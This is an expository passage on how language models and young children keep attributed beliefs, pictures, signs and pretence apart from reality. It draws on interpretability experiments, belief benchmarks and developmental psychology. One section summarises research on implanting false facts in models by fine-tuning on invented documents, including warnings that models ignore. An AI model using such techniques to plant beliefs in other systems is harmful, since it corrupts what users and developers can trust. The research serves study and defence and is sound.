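The researchers first compared two ways a model can come to attribute a belief. The text may assert it ("Anna believes the cup is blue"), or the model may have to infer it from what a character saw. They found a slot for asserted beliefs and tested it on inferred ones, then did the reverse. In models without instruction training, each slot's effect on the other kind of answer was 74% to 97% as large as its effect on its own kind. In a Qwen model with instruction training, the figures were 47% in one direction and 89% in the other. Each slot had eight dimensions, and the two shared roughly three.

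Models still need an extra step to infer a belief that the text doesn't assert. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, the answer about her belief changed at least 98% of the time in all three models. Adding a sentence about who saw what almost never changed the answer about an asserted belief. The models therefore seem to work out what Carol believes from what she saw, then store the result where they would have stored a direct statement of her belief.

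Steele and colleagues found the slot with questions about Anna's belief, then used it while the model was answering questions about the *real* cup. It worked almost as well. The effect was 87% of the slot's own range in OLMo-2-7B, 89% in Mistral-7B and 95% in Qwen2.5-14B, although they summarise it as 89% to 95%. Using a randomly chosen part of the activations instead had almost no effect. The result held at five depths in one model, and also when the stories were about materials instead of colours.

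So the slot holds "blue" or "red" without marking it as believed or real. The experiment shows that answers about Anna's belief and answers about the cup go through the same kind of storage. It doesn't show that changing Anna's belief changes how the model represents the cup itself, because each swap replaces the colour the model is about to give in answer to one question.

The activations for the colour words themselves do mark whether a colour is in a belief clause or a reality clause. A probe that Steele and colleagues trained on these activations told the two apart without error in layers 1 to 28 of an instruction-trained Qwen model. But the words just before the colour differ between the two clauses, so the probe may be detecting little more than whether "believes" came earlier in the sentence. The slot that controls the answer also doesn't depend on what the probe detects.

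### The router

The models answered the questions about belief and reality differently, so if the slot doesn't distinguish the two, something else must. When asked about Anna, they gave the colour she believed it was 82% to 100% of the time and the real colour at most 3% of the time. Steele and colleagues found the difference in the activations at the end of the question, in a part they call a router.

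They found this by copying a small part of a model's activations from one text to the end of a question about another. In the text about Anna, she believes her cup is blue, but it is really red, and a model completing "The cup is" will usually output "red". The copied activations come from a second text, in which someone believes that a hat is green. If they carry a colour, the model should output "green". If they carry an instruction to report what someone believes, it should output "blue", a colour that the second text never mentions.

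The models said "blue" in every case. A part taken from a text about reality had the opposite effect, changing an answer about belief to the real colour. The belief router and the reality router are different parts of the activations. When one was used in place of the other, it had at most 28% of the right router's effect, just under the 30% limit that the researchers had set before testing the Mistral and OLMo models.

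Steele and colleagues also removed each router from an ordinary run with no swapped activations:

| Model | Question about | Correct before removal | Correct after removing the matching router |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Anna's belief | 96% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Reality | 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Anna's belief | 60% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reality | 77% | 2% |

The answers shifted towards the other colour, so the models could still name colours. Removing the other router, or a random part of the same size, made little difference. These results are the best evidence that the models use the routers when nobody is interfering with them.

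The results come mostly from models with seven or fourteen billion parameters, which are small by 2026 standards, and from short sentences built on a few patterns. The seven-billion-parameter Qwen models reached the accuracy the researchers required on only one of five samples of sentences, while the larger Qwen model did so on all five. One check on the routers also failed. When a Qwen model was already answering about Anna's belief, copying in the belief router should have changed nothing, but it partly disrupted the answer. Steele and colleagues think this happened because the copied activations differed slightly from those the model normally produces.

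### Anna's view of Ben's view

The researchers also tested the model on beliefs about beliefs. For example, Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the model has to complete "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is". Qwen2.5-7B got 9% of these right before instruction training and 94% after. The earlier version evidently had most of the ability the task requires, because it reached 100% when the prompt led it through Ben's belief first and then Anna's view of it.

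These scores are easy to overrate. Ben does think the cup is blue, so a model that ignores Anna and reports Ben's belief will be right every time. The same problem applies to the finding that the slot for Ben's belief controlled the answer about Anna's view of it at 90% of its own range, because the model may be answering the same simple question about Ben in both cases.

A better test needs three colours, so that Anna is wrong about what Ben believes. Steele and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-14B with a deception story of this kind and found a separate router for the nested belief. Neither this router nor the one for ordinary beliefs affected answers about the other kind of belief. The finding comes from one model, and the researchers present it as preliminary.

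### How this compares with Leslie's quotation marks

Leslie thought that decoupled content loses its usual effects on what a system concludes. The models pass the simplest version of this requirement, because "Anna believes the cup is blue" doesn't make them say that the cup is blue. But the experiments only asked the models to name a colour, and didn't ask them to draw conclusions from Anna's belief, such as whether she would put the cup in the dishwasher, or check that the models kept those conclusions separate from their own conclusions about the cup.

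The shared slot fits Leslie's proposal quite well. He thought that the mind represents pretended or believed content in the same code as ordinary content, with quotation marks added. A value slot that holds either colour is close to that ordinary code, and the router serves some of the function of the quotation marks. But in Leslie's account the mind adds the marks when it copies the content, whereas the model selects between belief and reality when it reaches the question.

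The models seem to need a signal for reality too, whereas in Leslie's account a primary representation needs no mark. They do tend to treat reality as the default, giving the real colour for plain "The cup is" in at least 75% of cases. But when Steele and colleagues removed the reality router, the models could no longer answer correctly about reality.

The evidence is weakest for the attitude. In one Qwen model, a router trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", so it doesn't respond to just one word. But in a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), Steele, Wen and Han found that much the same mechanism handles paintings and hypothetical cases, so the router seems more like the quotation marks than like Leslie's BELIEVE. The main experiments also had only one believer in each text, so they can't show whether the router selects *Anna's* belief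 or just whatever somebody believes.

A more basic doubt is whether these experiments involve the model's own view of the world. "In reality the cup is red" is just another sentence in the prompt, and a model could keep two sentences apart without holding either true. A stronger test contrasts someone's belief with something the model learned in training.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mechanist* with an AI system that designs and runs its own experiments on language models. In their example, a model knows that the 2026 World Cup final is in New Jersey and reads that James believes it is in Los Angeles. The model can err by answering "Los Angeles" when asked where the final is, or "New Jersey" when asked where James believes it is. Wang and colleagues report both errors across GPT, Gemini, Claude and several open models.

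They also looked for the parts responsible in Pythia-1B, a small older model. Switching off one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) reduced correct answers about the other person's belief from 86% to 34%, while 71% of answers about reality were still correct. Switching off three other heads reduced correct answers about reality from 78% to 21% and raised correct answers about belief to 100%.

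Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has separate heads for questions about belief and questions about reality. Copying is a simpler explanation for half of this result. In the World Cup example, Los Angeles is the only place in the text, so a model that repeats it will answer correctly about James's belief. Copying would explain why answers about belief became perfect when the researchers switched off the heads that bring in facts from training, and why the ability to give those answers appeared early in training. The heads that support answers about reality are more interesting, because they help the model give a fact despite the text in front of it.

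### When the user is the one who is wrong

The best-known cases of models failing to keep attributed beliefs apart from reality come from KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions about knowledge and belief. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2025) used it to test 24 models. In one task, a user says "I believe that" followed by a claim, then asks whether they believe it. The correct answer is yes, whether or not the claim is true. GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time when the claim was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1, which was trained to reason at length, fell from over 90% on true claims to 14.4% on false ones.

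Newer models handle false beliefs better when the believer is someone other than the user. According to a press release published by Nature Asia (2025), models from GPT-4o onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. When the belief was introduced with "Mary believes that", their accuracy was only 1.6% lower for false beliefs. Older models had trouble with both, and their accuracy fell by 15.5% when Mary's belief was false.

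A model that couldn't represent a false belief should also fail with Mary. The newer models' errors look more like a tendency to correct the user. James Zou, who led the study, gives an example in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*. If he tells ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10% of their brains and then asks what fraction he believes they use, it replies that the 10% figure is a myth.

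Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested this explanation on ten open models, including four from the Qwen 3.5 series released in 2026. They replaced "believe" with seventeen other expressions. Accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones with "I believe", and 50 points higher with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims. This reversal is what we would expect if the models judge whether the claim is true instead of what the user said about it, since it makes sense to doubt something false.

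Much of the models' written reasoning is consistent with this. In 43% of a sample, the models mainly checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, those responses were correct 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the others. Nguyen and Salim then added an instruction that either required the models to check the claim or told them not to. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for false claims.

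| What the user says | No instruction | Must check the claim | Must not check the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" | 48% | 37% | 81% |
| "I vaguely remember" | 33% | 25% | 62% |
| "I am 80% confident" | 57% | 36% | 82% |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69% | 61% | 81% |

One sentence in the prompt therefore removes much of the problem. Since the right answer is always yes, the instruction might just make models more willing to say yes. Nguyen and Salim didn't test this with questions such as "Do I *not* believe it?", but a different experiment of theirs provides some evidence against that explanation. In Llama 3.1 8B, they reduced the attention from the answer to the claim. Correct answers about users' false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%, while the model's ability to recognise the same claims as false hardly changed (83% to 80%). In the other nine models,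 the same change had little effect or mixed effects.

The habit explanation is convincing for the newer models in KaBLE, and it resembles Leslie's view that three-year-olds have the concept of belief but give the default answer. A judge who sees a model fail a question phrased with "I believe" should repeat the question about a third person and tell the model to report the belief without assessing it. Passing such a question shows little, though, because the text contains the answer almost word for word. Nguyen and Salim tested no closed models, so it is unclear how far the strongest systems of late 2026 still have the habit.

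### Learning from a text marked as false

So far the false content has been in the prompt. A model can also be trained on such content, which changes its weights and so affects all its later answers.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of giving Llama 3.3 70B false claims, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F. One was to put the claim in the prompt, in the most persuasive wording the researchers could find. The other was to fine-tune the model (train it further) on 40,000 invented articles, textbook pages and other documents written as if the claim were true.

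Putting a false claim in a model's prompt and fine-tuning the model on it both changed what the model did. For example, it used the wrong temperature when asked to write code for a smart oven. The researchers then told the models to ignore what they had been taught and reason from common sense, or had another model argue with them. The model with the claim in its prompt often went back to the truth, while the fine-tuned one usually defended the false claim. Fine-tuning worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model fine-tuned on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

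A model's own view can usually still be recovered when a false claim appears in the prompt, but training on documents that contain the claim can replace that view. Slocum and colleagues wanted the model to accept the claims. For decoupling, it matters more whether a warning in the documents would keep the model from accepting them.

Language models fine-tuned on a story labelled as false mostly fail to keep it apart from reality. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents about invented events, such as the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. The documents warned repeatedly that the story was false. When such a document was in the prompt, the models treated the story as false. After training on the documents, they answered a wide range of questions as if Sheeran had won. In a large Qwen 3.5 model, the average rate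 of belief in the invented claims rose from 2.5% to 88.6%.

The same text thus has opposite effects depending on whether the model reads it or trains on it. While reading, the model can use "this is false" to decide how to treat the rest of the document. Training adjusts the model to predict each word, and most of them describe Sheeran winning, which may be why the warning has so little influence. The result is close to what Leslie called representational abuse, in which pretended content goes straight into the system's knowledge of the world.

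Labels that connect the story with a source may work better. A user of the forum LessWrong, gabeorosan, repeated the experiment with different introductions. "The document below is false" had little effect, but models believed the story noticeably less if the introduction attributed it to a known fiction author or had a credible expert deny it. These informal experiments suggest that models learn better from framings that are common in ordinary text, such as naming a novel's author, than from rare ones, such as declaring a long article untrue.

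In a LessWrong discussion of *Negation Neglect*, a reader asked whether a model would come to believe that Sheeran had won a medal if he won one in a popular novel and nobody had written that it didn't happen in real life. Models train on a lot of fiction, but also on reviews, encyclopedia entries and sports results that contradict it. The fine-tuning experiments don't show how much of a model's protection against believing fiction comes from these other texts and how much comes from recognising a novel as fiction.

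Researchers can train a model to keep some claims apart from what it otherwise believes, at least under favourable conditions. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training on about half a million examples covering 1,025 facts, each stated in a tag at the start of the prompt. One of these was that Jupiter's Great Red Spot had disappeared. The model was meant to accept a claim when its tag was present and otherwise answer as before. This worked at the lowest of three learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the model. At the two higher rates, the model came to believe the claims even without the tag.

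The tag switches the model's own view and does not refer to any believer. A model trained this way may output that the Great Red Spot has gone when the tag is present and that it is still there when the tag is absent, without representing the difference as a disagreement between two people.

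## Testing whether belief is told apart from pictures, signs and pretence

A system could use just two labels, "real" and "not real", to keep Anna's belief that the cup is blue separate from the fact that it is red. It would label her belief "not real", along with paintings, games and last week's photographs, and it could still correctly answer questions about what she thinks and what is true. But Perner pointed out that labels of this kind don't distinguish a mistake from a game.

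Comparing her belief with other things that present the cup as blue can expose this. Suppose the cup was blue until Ben painted it red.

| What presents the cup as blue | What it is about | Is it wrong now? | What happens when Anna sees the red cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph from before the repainting | The cup as it was | No | The photograph stays as it is |
| A label on the cupboard: "blue cup inside" | The cup as it is now | Yes | The label stays wrong until someone replaces it |
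| A game in which the cup is blue | The cup in the game | No | The game can go on |
| Anna's belief | The cup as it is now | Yes | She is surprised and changes her mind |

Anna's belief and the label both misrepresent the cup as it is now, while the photograph and the game do not. A system that meets Perner's standard should make this distinction. A system that meets Leslie's standard should also expect Anna, unlike the label, to act on the mistake and to be surprised by the truth.

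Two other checks are easier to set up. One is to make the attributed content true. Leslie mentions two sisters, described by the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, whose favourite game was pretending to be sisters. Because they really are sisters, a system with only the labels "real" and "not real" would have to label the content "real" and would miss the pretence. The other is to include several unreal colours in one text. If the cup is red, Anna believes it is blue and a painting shows it as green, the label "not real" fits both blue and green, so the system can't use it to tell which colour Anna believes the cup is.

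### Out-of-date photographs

In 1990 the psychologist Deborah Zaitchik replaced the believer in the false-belief task with a camera. She reasoned in her abstract that if young children fail the original task because they don't understand minds, as some researchers thought, they should have no such trouble with photographs.

The children first practised with a Polaroid camera and watched a picture develop. Then they saw a puppet show in which Bert photographs Rubber Duckie on the bed and Ernie puts her back in the bathtub. The experimenter held up the photograph with its back to the child and asked, "In the picture, where is Rubber Duckie?"

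Children found questions about a photograph no easier than questions about a false belief. *Misrepresentation and Referential Confusion*, by Perner, Leekam and colleagues, combines two of Zaitchik's experiments. Among three-year-olds, 41% answered correctly about a false belief and 31% about a photograph. Among four-year-olds, the figures were 84% and 61%.

Zaitchik checked whether the younger children simply couldn't keep track of two objects when a machine had operated on only one of them. The test used a tube with a rod across it. Pulling the rod let one toy drop into a hidden trap, and a second toy then stayed at the top. Three-year-olds could tell which toy was where on 84% of trials. Their trouble therefore seemed to be with representations, mental or not, and researchers took the result as support for Perner's claim that children come to understand representation in general at about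 four.

### What autistic children added

Leslie used the same task to argue for the opposite view. He could already cite the 1985 study, in which most of the autistic children failed a false-belief task. In the early 1990s, Leekam and Perner, and separately Leslie and Thaiss, gave autistic children both belief and photograph tasks. The children failed the belief questions but passed the photograph questions. Other studies found that autistic children also did well with out-of-date maps and drawings.

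The belief task and the photograph task both require a child to remember an earlier scene, ignore the present one and answer about the earlier one. Autistic children can do all this, since they pass the photograph task, so Leslie concluded that they fail the belief task because of something that only beliefs require. He thought this was the ability to build M-representations. Typical three-year-olds fail both tasks, which he explained by a weak selection processor, the general mechanism for setting aside the default answer. In his model, then, three-year-olds can build M-representations well but have trouble setting aside the default answer, and autistic children show the reverse pattern.

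The argument depends on the two tasks differing only in that one concerns a mind. Iao and Leekam (2014), in *Non-Specificity and Theory of Mind*, point out that autistic children understand goals and intentions, so it would be wrong to conclude that they have no understanding of minds. They also cite a study in which autistic children failed a photograph task, but the camera in that version photographed an empty screen, which may have made the task harder for other reasons.

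### Why an old photograph is not false

Perner objected that the photograph task leaves out what makes a false belief difficult to understand. Bert's photograph correctly shows where Rubber Duckie was, and it isn't meant to show where she is now. Maxi's belief is false because it is meant to match where his chocolate is now, and it doesn't.

Leslie noticed this difference too. In 1994 he wrote that an old photograph becomes comparable to a false belief only when somebody wrongly takes it to show the current situation, and that the mistake is then the person's, not the picture's. He was arguing against Perner's multiple models, but the point also weakens his own subtraction. If the photograph misrepresents nothing, autistic children could pass the photograph task and still have trouble with every kind of misrepresentation.

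Perner and Leekam, with three colleagues, looked for evidence that the two tasks draw on different abilities. In their first experiment, a doll changed her dress after a friend had seen her or a camera had photographed her. Average scores were again similar. Among three-year-olds, 34% passed the belief question and 37% passed the photograph question. But 28 of the 66 children aged three and four passed one task and failed the other, and the correlation between the tasks was only .15. If both tasks relied on the same understanding of representation, children's results on them should have matched much more closely.

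In a later experiment with 36 children, the experimenters sometimes had the child look at the back of the photograph while answering, and correct answers rose from about 35% to 67%. When the child looked at the person with the false belief instead, correct answers rose only from 28% to 33%. The back of a photograph doesn't show what is on the front, so Perner and colleagues concluded that many children had been answering about the wrong scene, taking a question about the doll in the picture as a question about the doll in front of them. Another experiment supports this conclusion. The experimenters asked about a second doll, who had received a copy of the first doll's shirt print and never changed it, so the question could be about only one print. In a group of bright young children, 94% answered correctly without any help.

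Perner and his colleagues inferred that the remaining difficulty with beliefs is their falseness. But when Leslie and Roth gave three-year-olds a standard false-belief story and a closely matched one in which Sally's belief was incomplete but true, the children found the two equally hard. So falseness is probably not their main obstacle in the standard story, though the result doesn't show that they understand what it is for a belief to be false.

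To make the two questions match, the experimenters asked some children, "In Mary's head, what is on Peter's shirt?" The children answered correctly 8% of the time, compared with 53% when the question was what Mary *thinks*. Perner and his colleagues took this to show that children don't conceive of beliefs as pictures in the head. A simpler possibility is that the children didn't understand the strange question. Matching the grammar of two questions can make one of them less natural, and a lower score may then reflect the wording.

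Success with an old photograph demonstrates less than it seems to, because a system with only Perner's multiple models could manage it.

### The signpost that points the wrong way

A false sign is a better match for a false belief. A signpost is supposed to show where something is now, so if the thing moves and the signpost doesn't, the signpost is wrong. Parkin described a false-sign task in an unpublished 1994 thesis. The child sees a signpost pointing to where an object is, the object moves, and the experimenter asks where the signpost shows the object to be.

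Perner and Leekam (2008), in *The curious incident of the photo that was accused of being false*, argued that Leslie's argument needed this comparison. They reported that children's performance on beliefs is strongly associated with their performance on signs but not on photographs, and that autistic children also have severe difficulty with a misleading signal. Leekam, Perner and colleagues (2008), in *False signs and the non‐specificity of theory of mind*, found that the link between beliefs and photographs disappeared once they controlled for the children's verbal age and performance on signs. There is also some evidence from training. Iao, Leekam and colleagues (2011), in *Further Evidence for Nonspecificity of Theory of Mind in Preschoolers*, tested whether practice with either beliefs or signs helps with the other. Iao and Leekam later described the two skills as potentially transferable,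 whereas an earlier study had found no transfer between beliefs and photographs.

Language might explain the association. "Where does she think that the block is?" and "Where does the sign show that the block is?" have the same complex grammar, and "Where is the block in the picture?" is simpler. Iao and Leekam therefore devised a sign task that needed hardly any words:

1. The child learns that an electric signpost turns towards the box that holds a block, as long as someone has plugged it in.
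2. A woman plugs in the signpost and places two closed boxes on either side of it. A screen hides the signpost, but a noise shows that it is turning.
3. She unplugs it and swaps the boxes, so it now points to the wrong one.
4. She briefly removes the screen, and the child chooses a box.

In the signpost task, the child has to choose the box that the signpost does not point to. In the matching belief task, a woman who has missed the swap puts a marker on the box where she thinks the block is. In the photograph task, the clue is a picture of the boxes' contents taken before the swap. In all three tasks, the child doesn't know where the block is until the end, so they have no known answer to suppress.

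Iao and Leekam tested forty children aged three to six and found a correlation of .52 between belief and sign scores after controlling for verbal age and photograph scores. The corresponding correlation between belief and photograph scores was .26, which was not significant. They then tested eighteen autistic children with an average age of nearly nine, and eighteen typically developing children matched for verbal age and non-verbal IQ. The autistic children did no better than chance on beliefs or signs but were above chance on photographs. The typically developing children were above chance on all three.

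This is what Perner's account predicts, but the study is too small to settle it. Scoring above chance on one task but not on another doesn't establish that performance on the two tasks differs. The two groups' patterns across the tasks did not differ significantly (p = .10), and scores on signs did not differ reliably from scores on photographs.

Leslie's defenders can also say that a sign involves a mind, because somebody puts it up to tell people something. A child who has trouble thinking about that person might therefore have trouble with the sign. Iao and Leekam compare their unplugged signpost to an electric clock after a power cut, which we know is wrong without thinking about whoever caused the cut. This seems to be a good answer for their task and a good reason for judges to use broken instruments instead of handwritten notices.

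Some evidence from adults supports Leslie. In a 2010 study by Cohen and German, people watched an actress hide an object and draw an arrow or a map to show where it was. They were then faster to judge statements about what she thought than statements about what the arrow showed, as we might expect if the mind has a specialised mechanism for beliefs. Iao and Leekam reply that the viewers never saw the arrow itself, so they may have had to work out what the actress believed before they could tell what she had drawn.

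Brain research has the same problem choosing a control. Researchers have often looked for areas specialised for thinking about minds by comparing brain activity during false-belief stories and photograph stories. If Perner is right, that comparison also picks up areas that respond to misrepresentation. Iao and Leekam cite two studies in which brain activity for false signs was more like activity for false beliefs than activity for photographs was. The resemblance was clearest in the left temporo-parietal junction, an area above and behind the ear, while the same area on the right responded more to beliefs than to signs. Both accounts may therefore be partly right, with one part of the brain handling wrong representations in general and another responding more to beliefs.

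Evidence from brain injury is hard to reconcile with a simple version of either Leslie's or Perner's view. In *Testing the domain-specificity of a theory of mind deficit in brain-injured patients*, Apperly, Samson and colleagues compared eleven patients on wordless belief and photograph tasks and found strikingly similar patterns. Leslie would expect some patients to fail only the belief tasks, and Perner would expect patients who had trouble with misrepresentation to find photographs easier. But these patients had to use an old photograph to work out where something was now, which is more than Zaitchik's task requires.

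The sign results weaken Leslie's argument from autism but not his standard, which doesn't depend on humans having a mechanism used only for reasoning about minds. A system could recognise that Anna and a broken signpost are both wrong about the cup, but treat them exactly alike and never expect Anna to look for the cup or change her mind.

### Pretending, and what Moe has in mind

The last comparison is with pretence, which differs from belief mostly in what happens next. Leslie distinguished the two by their function. Beliefs ought to be true, so a false belief is a failure, but pretences are normally false without anything having gone wrong. If Ben tells Anna "the cup is red", he corrects her if she was mistaken about its colour, but only interrupts her if she was pretending it was another colour. A judge can describe both cases with the same colours and ask whether Ben has told Anna anything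 she didn't know.

The story is best told without the words "believes" and "pretends", because a system could learn a separate set of phrases for each. It can instead say that Anna left before the painting, or that she watched it and winked at Ben before asking for "the blue one".

Lillard's Moe task tests whether a system understands that pretending depends on what the pretender has in mind. Moe is a troll who hops like a kangaroo but doesn't know what a kangaroo is. Most four-year-olds wrongly say that he is pretending to be one. In later experiments, children did better when the pretence involved fantasy characters, whether or not there was much action, so their errors depend partly on the material. Since many children fail the Moe task but pass false-belief tasks, passing it would be a poor requirement for judging that a system attributes beliefs.

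The Moe test is more useful for a system that has already passed the easier tests. Moe probably appears in a language model's training data, so the test should use a new example. Suppose Anna holds a cup to her ear and talks into it, but has never heard of a telephone. A system that classifies behaviour by how it looks will report that she is pretending to telephone, while one that understands pretending as a state of mind will not.

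### One switch for nine kinds of context

Inside language models, belief shares a good deal with paintings and hypothetical cases. In their companion paper, Steele and colleagues gave models texts such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." In other texts, the unreal colour came from a belief, a dream, a film, something a person said, the past, yesterday, a hypothetical case or a mere possibility.

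They had already found the router that selects between Anna's colour and the real one. Now they asked whether each kind of context has a router of its own. They trained a small part of the activations, a subspace, to switch a model's answer to the unreal colour in one kind of context. They then used it without changes in another kind. To summarise how well it carried over, they calculated a transfer index:

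index = (*t* − *r*) / (*w* − *r*)

Here *w* is the share of answers that switch when the subspace is applied to the kind of context it was trained for, *t* is the share that switch on other kinds, and *r* is the share that switch with a random subspace of the same size. An index of 0 means the subspace does no better than a random one on other kinds of context, and 1 means it works as well on them as on the kind it was trained for. The comparison with random subspaces matters because they switched 28% to 38% of answers.

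| Model | Switched on its own kind | Switched on other kinds | Transfer index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 81–85% | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 100% | 92% | 0.89 |
| Falcon3-3B | 100% | 79–84% | 0.71 |

The researchers decided beforehand to count 0.7 as a shared mechanism. Falcon3 only just reaches this, and its three runs ranged from 0.66 to 0.74. The full set of swaps also covered only five of the nine kinds of context. Still, the sharing is substantial, and it extended to a kind of context outside the set. A subspace trained on the past switched answers about the future 81% to 90% of the time.

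Belief had no special place among the nine kinds. Probes showed that the kinds form loose families, with belief close to reported speech, the past close to yesterday, and paintings close to films and dreams. Belief was no further from hypothetical cases than one family usually is from another. Only painting stood out, because subspaces trained on paintings controlled the other kinds less well.

This could fit Leslie's account, since he proposed one form of decoupling for every attitude. On this reading, the shared router serves the function of his quotation marks, and we should look for BELIEVE and PRETEND elsewhere. The families found by the probes might be a trace of them.

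Perner could reply that the models have multiple labelled situations. Neither yesterday's cup nor a hypothetical one is the content of anybody's attitude. If the same switch serves for "yesterday" and for "Anna believes", the models treat her belief as one more situation in which the cup is blue.

The result for the past favours Perner's reading, because Leslie insisted that keeping times apart is different from decoupling. A mechanism that does both is more general than the one he described. It could still be part of what his standard requires, but finding it in a model is not evidence that the model represents attitudes.

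The labels would at least have to distinguish more than "real" from "not real". When a text gave one object different colours in up to four contexts, the small Qwen model answered correctly between 85% and 95% of the time. Larger models trained to follow instructions also separate "Alice used to believe the cup was blue" from what she believes now. Steele and colleagues found one router for the past belief and another for the present one. Neither router affected answers about the other belief, although both used much the same value slot. They found a similar separation for a painting that someone has a belief about.

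Models sometimes fail to make these finer distinctions. Given "X might believe the cup is blue" and "X believes it is red", they tended to answer "red" when asked what X *might* believe. A model could again answer many of these questions correctly by matching the question's wording to a clause in the text.

The shared subspaces switch a model from reality to some unreal context. Steele and colleagues don't know whether the router for one unreal context can be told apart from the router for another when both contexts are present, which is the comparison that matters most here. If a text gives one colour for Anna's belief and another for a painting, a subspace trained on belief should bring out Anna's colour but not the painting's. If it brings out either, the model may be relying on something close to a "not real" label at that point.

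### The comparison still to be made

Behavioural tests of language models have begun to include pretence. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) adapted 46 tasks from psychology into more than 8,000 multiple-choice items and tested 22 models on them. One set of stories contrasts pretend play with mistaking one thing for another, which is the right kind of contrast. The best models, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored above 80% over all the tasks. GPT-5.1's score may be slightly inflated because it wrote many of the items from the researchers' examples, though people checked them. An average over 46 tasks can't show whether a model separates belief from pretence, and even a high score on the pretence stories would leave signs and photographs untested.

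Nobody seems to have given a language model matched questions about a false belief, a false sign and an old photograph and asked which of the three are wrong. Steele and colleagues included paintings, but no signs or out-of-date pictures. A suitable story is easy to write. Anna looks at a blue cup in a cupboard and leaves. A camera has photographed the cup, and a screen outside the cupboard shows the colour that a sensor detects. The power fails, leaving the screen stuck on "blue", and Ben then paints the cup red.

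"Blue" is the right answer about Anna, the photograph and the screen, and any system that keeps the earlier scene could give it. The useful questions come afterwards:

- Which of the three is wrong about the cup as it is now? Anna and the screen are, but not the photograph.
- Ben tells Anna what he did. Which of the three changes? Only Anna's belief does.
- The power comes back. Which changes now? Only the screen does.
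- Suppose instead that Anna watched Ben paint the cup and is calling it blue as a joke. Is she wrong about it? She isn't, though the screen still is.

The same story could be used to test the model's internal representations. Researchers could train a subspace to control whether the model calls the screen wrong, then test whether it also affects answers about Anna and the photograph. If the model represents misrepresentation in general, as Perner's standard requires, the subspace should affect answers about Anna but not about the photograph. If the model also represents believing as something only Anna does, a second subspace, trained on whether Anna will be surprised, should not affect answers about the screen.

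## Testing whether beliefs are tracked under the believer's own description

Suppose Anna correctly believes that the cup is blue but doesn't know that it is Ben's birthday present. If someone asks her what colour the cup is, she will say it is blue, but if they ask what colour Ben's present is, she will say she doesn't know. To predict both answers, a system must track how Anna thinks of the cup as well as which cup she is thinking of. Butterfill and Apperly's registrations can't capture how she thinks of it, because they relate her to the cup itself, regardless of how anyone describes it.

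### Why swapping names can change the truth

Swapping two names for the same thing can turn a true belief report into a false one, as the example of Clark Kent and Superman showed. Apperly's (1998) doctoral thesis, *Children's mental representation of referential relations*, uses the case of Oedipus, who believed that he was married to Jocasta but not that he was married to his mother, although Jocasta was his mother.

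Frege's distinction between what a name refers to and how it presents that thing explains why. He called the latter the name's sense. According to *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025), anyone who knows the language well enough can grasp it. "The cup" and "Ben's present" refer to the same object but differ in sense, and Anna's belief involves only the sense of "the cup".

The philosopher W. V. Quine started from quotation. The sentence "Little John was called 'Little John' because he was big" stays true if we replace the name at the start with "John", but becomes false if we replace the name inside the quotation marks. Quine called contexts where such a replacement can make a true sentence false referentially opaque. He proposed treating whatever follows "believes that" as a quotation, and Leslie's quotation marks belong to the same tradition.

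Quine knew that belief reports don't always work like quotations. "Anna believes that Ben's present is blue" has two readings:

- **About the thing itself** (philosophers say *de re*). There is a cup, which happens to be Ben's present, and Anna believes it is blue. This is true.
- **Under Anna's own description** (*de dicto*). Anna would agree with the words "Ben's present is blue". This is false.

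Leslie's notation can express both:

BELIEVE(Anna, "it is blue", Ben's present)
BELIEVE(Anna, "Ben's present is blue", this cup)

A name outside the quotation marks only tells us which thing the belief concerns, while a name inside them is part of what Anna thinks. Apperly objects that Leslie doesn't explain how a child would choose between the two readings. People use both all the time, usually without noticing. Someone could properly tell Ben, "Anna thinks your present is blue." A child or a language model that accepts this sentence may therefore be using a different reading from the tester's without misunderstanding Anna.

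### Opaque sentences and partial beliefs

Opacity is a property of sentences. Belief reports are opaque because beliefs are aspectual, meaning that people always think of a thing in some way and not in others.

Some opaque sentences have nothing to do with minds. Apperly, writing when Tony Blair was prime minister, gives the example "Last year the prime minister was John Major". Replacing "the prime minister" with "Tony Blair" gives the absurd "Last year Tony Blair was John Major". A system could avoid this mistake just by keeping last year separate from this year. It could handle many false beliefs in much the same way, by treating them as reports of an earlier situation. But Anna's belief about the cup is up to date and correct, and only leaves out that the cup is a present, so the system doesn't need to separate an earlier or imaginary situation from the real one.

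A system could also learn the rule "never swap names after 'believes'". It would reject "Anna believes that Ben's present is blue", but it couldn't use the rule to predict what Anna will do if someone sends her to fetch Ben's present. The rule is also too strict, because which names we can swap depends on what the believer knows. If John believes that the prime minister is Tony Blair, we would say he believes that the resident of No. 10 is Tony Blair, unless we thought he knew very little about politics.

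A good test should have the system predict what the believer will do, and should include a case in which the believer knows that two names refer to the same thing.

### The die that was also an eraser

The first experiments with children had them judge sentences about what a character thought. In a story that James Russell used in 1987, someone steals George's watch. The thief has curly red hair, but George doesn't know that. Russell asked children whether we can say that George thought, "I must find the man with the curly red hair." When Apperly repeated this with 47 children aged about six, 74% correctly said that George didn't know about the hair, but only 30% rejected the sentence about his thought.

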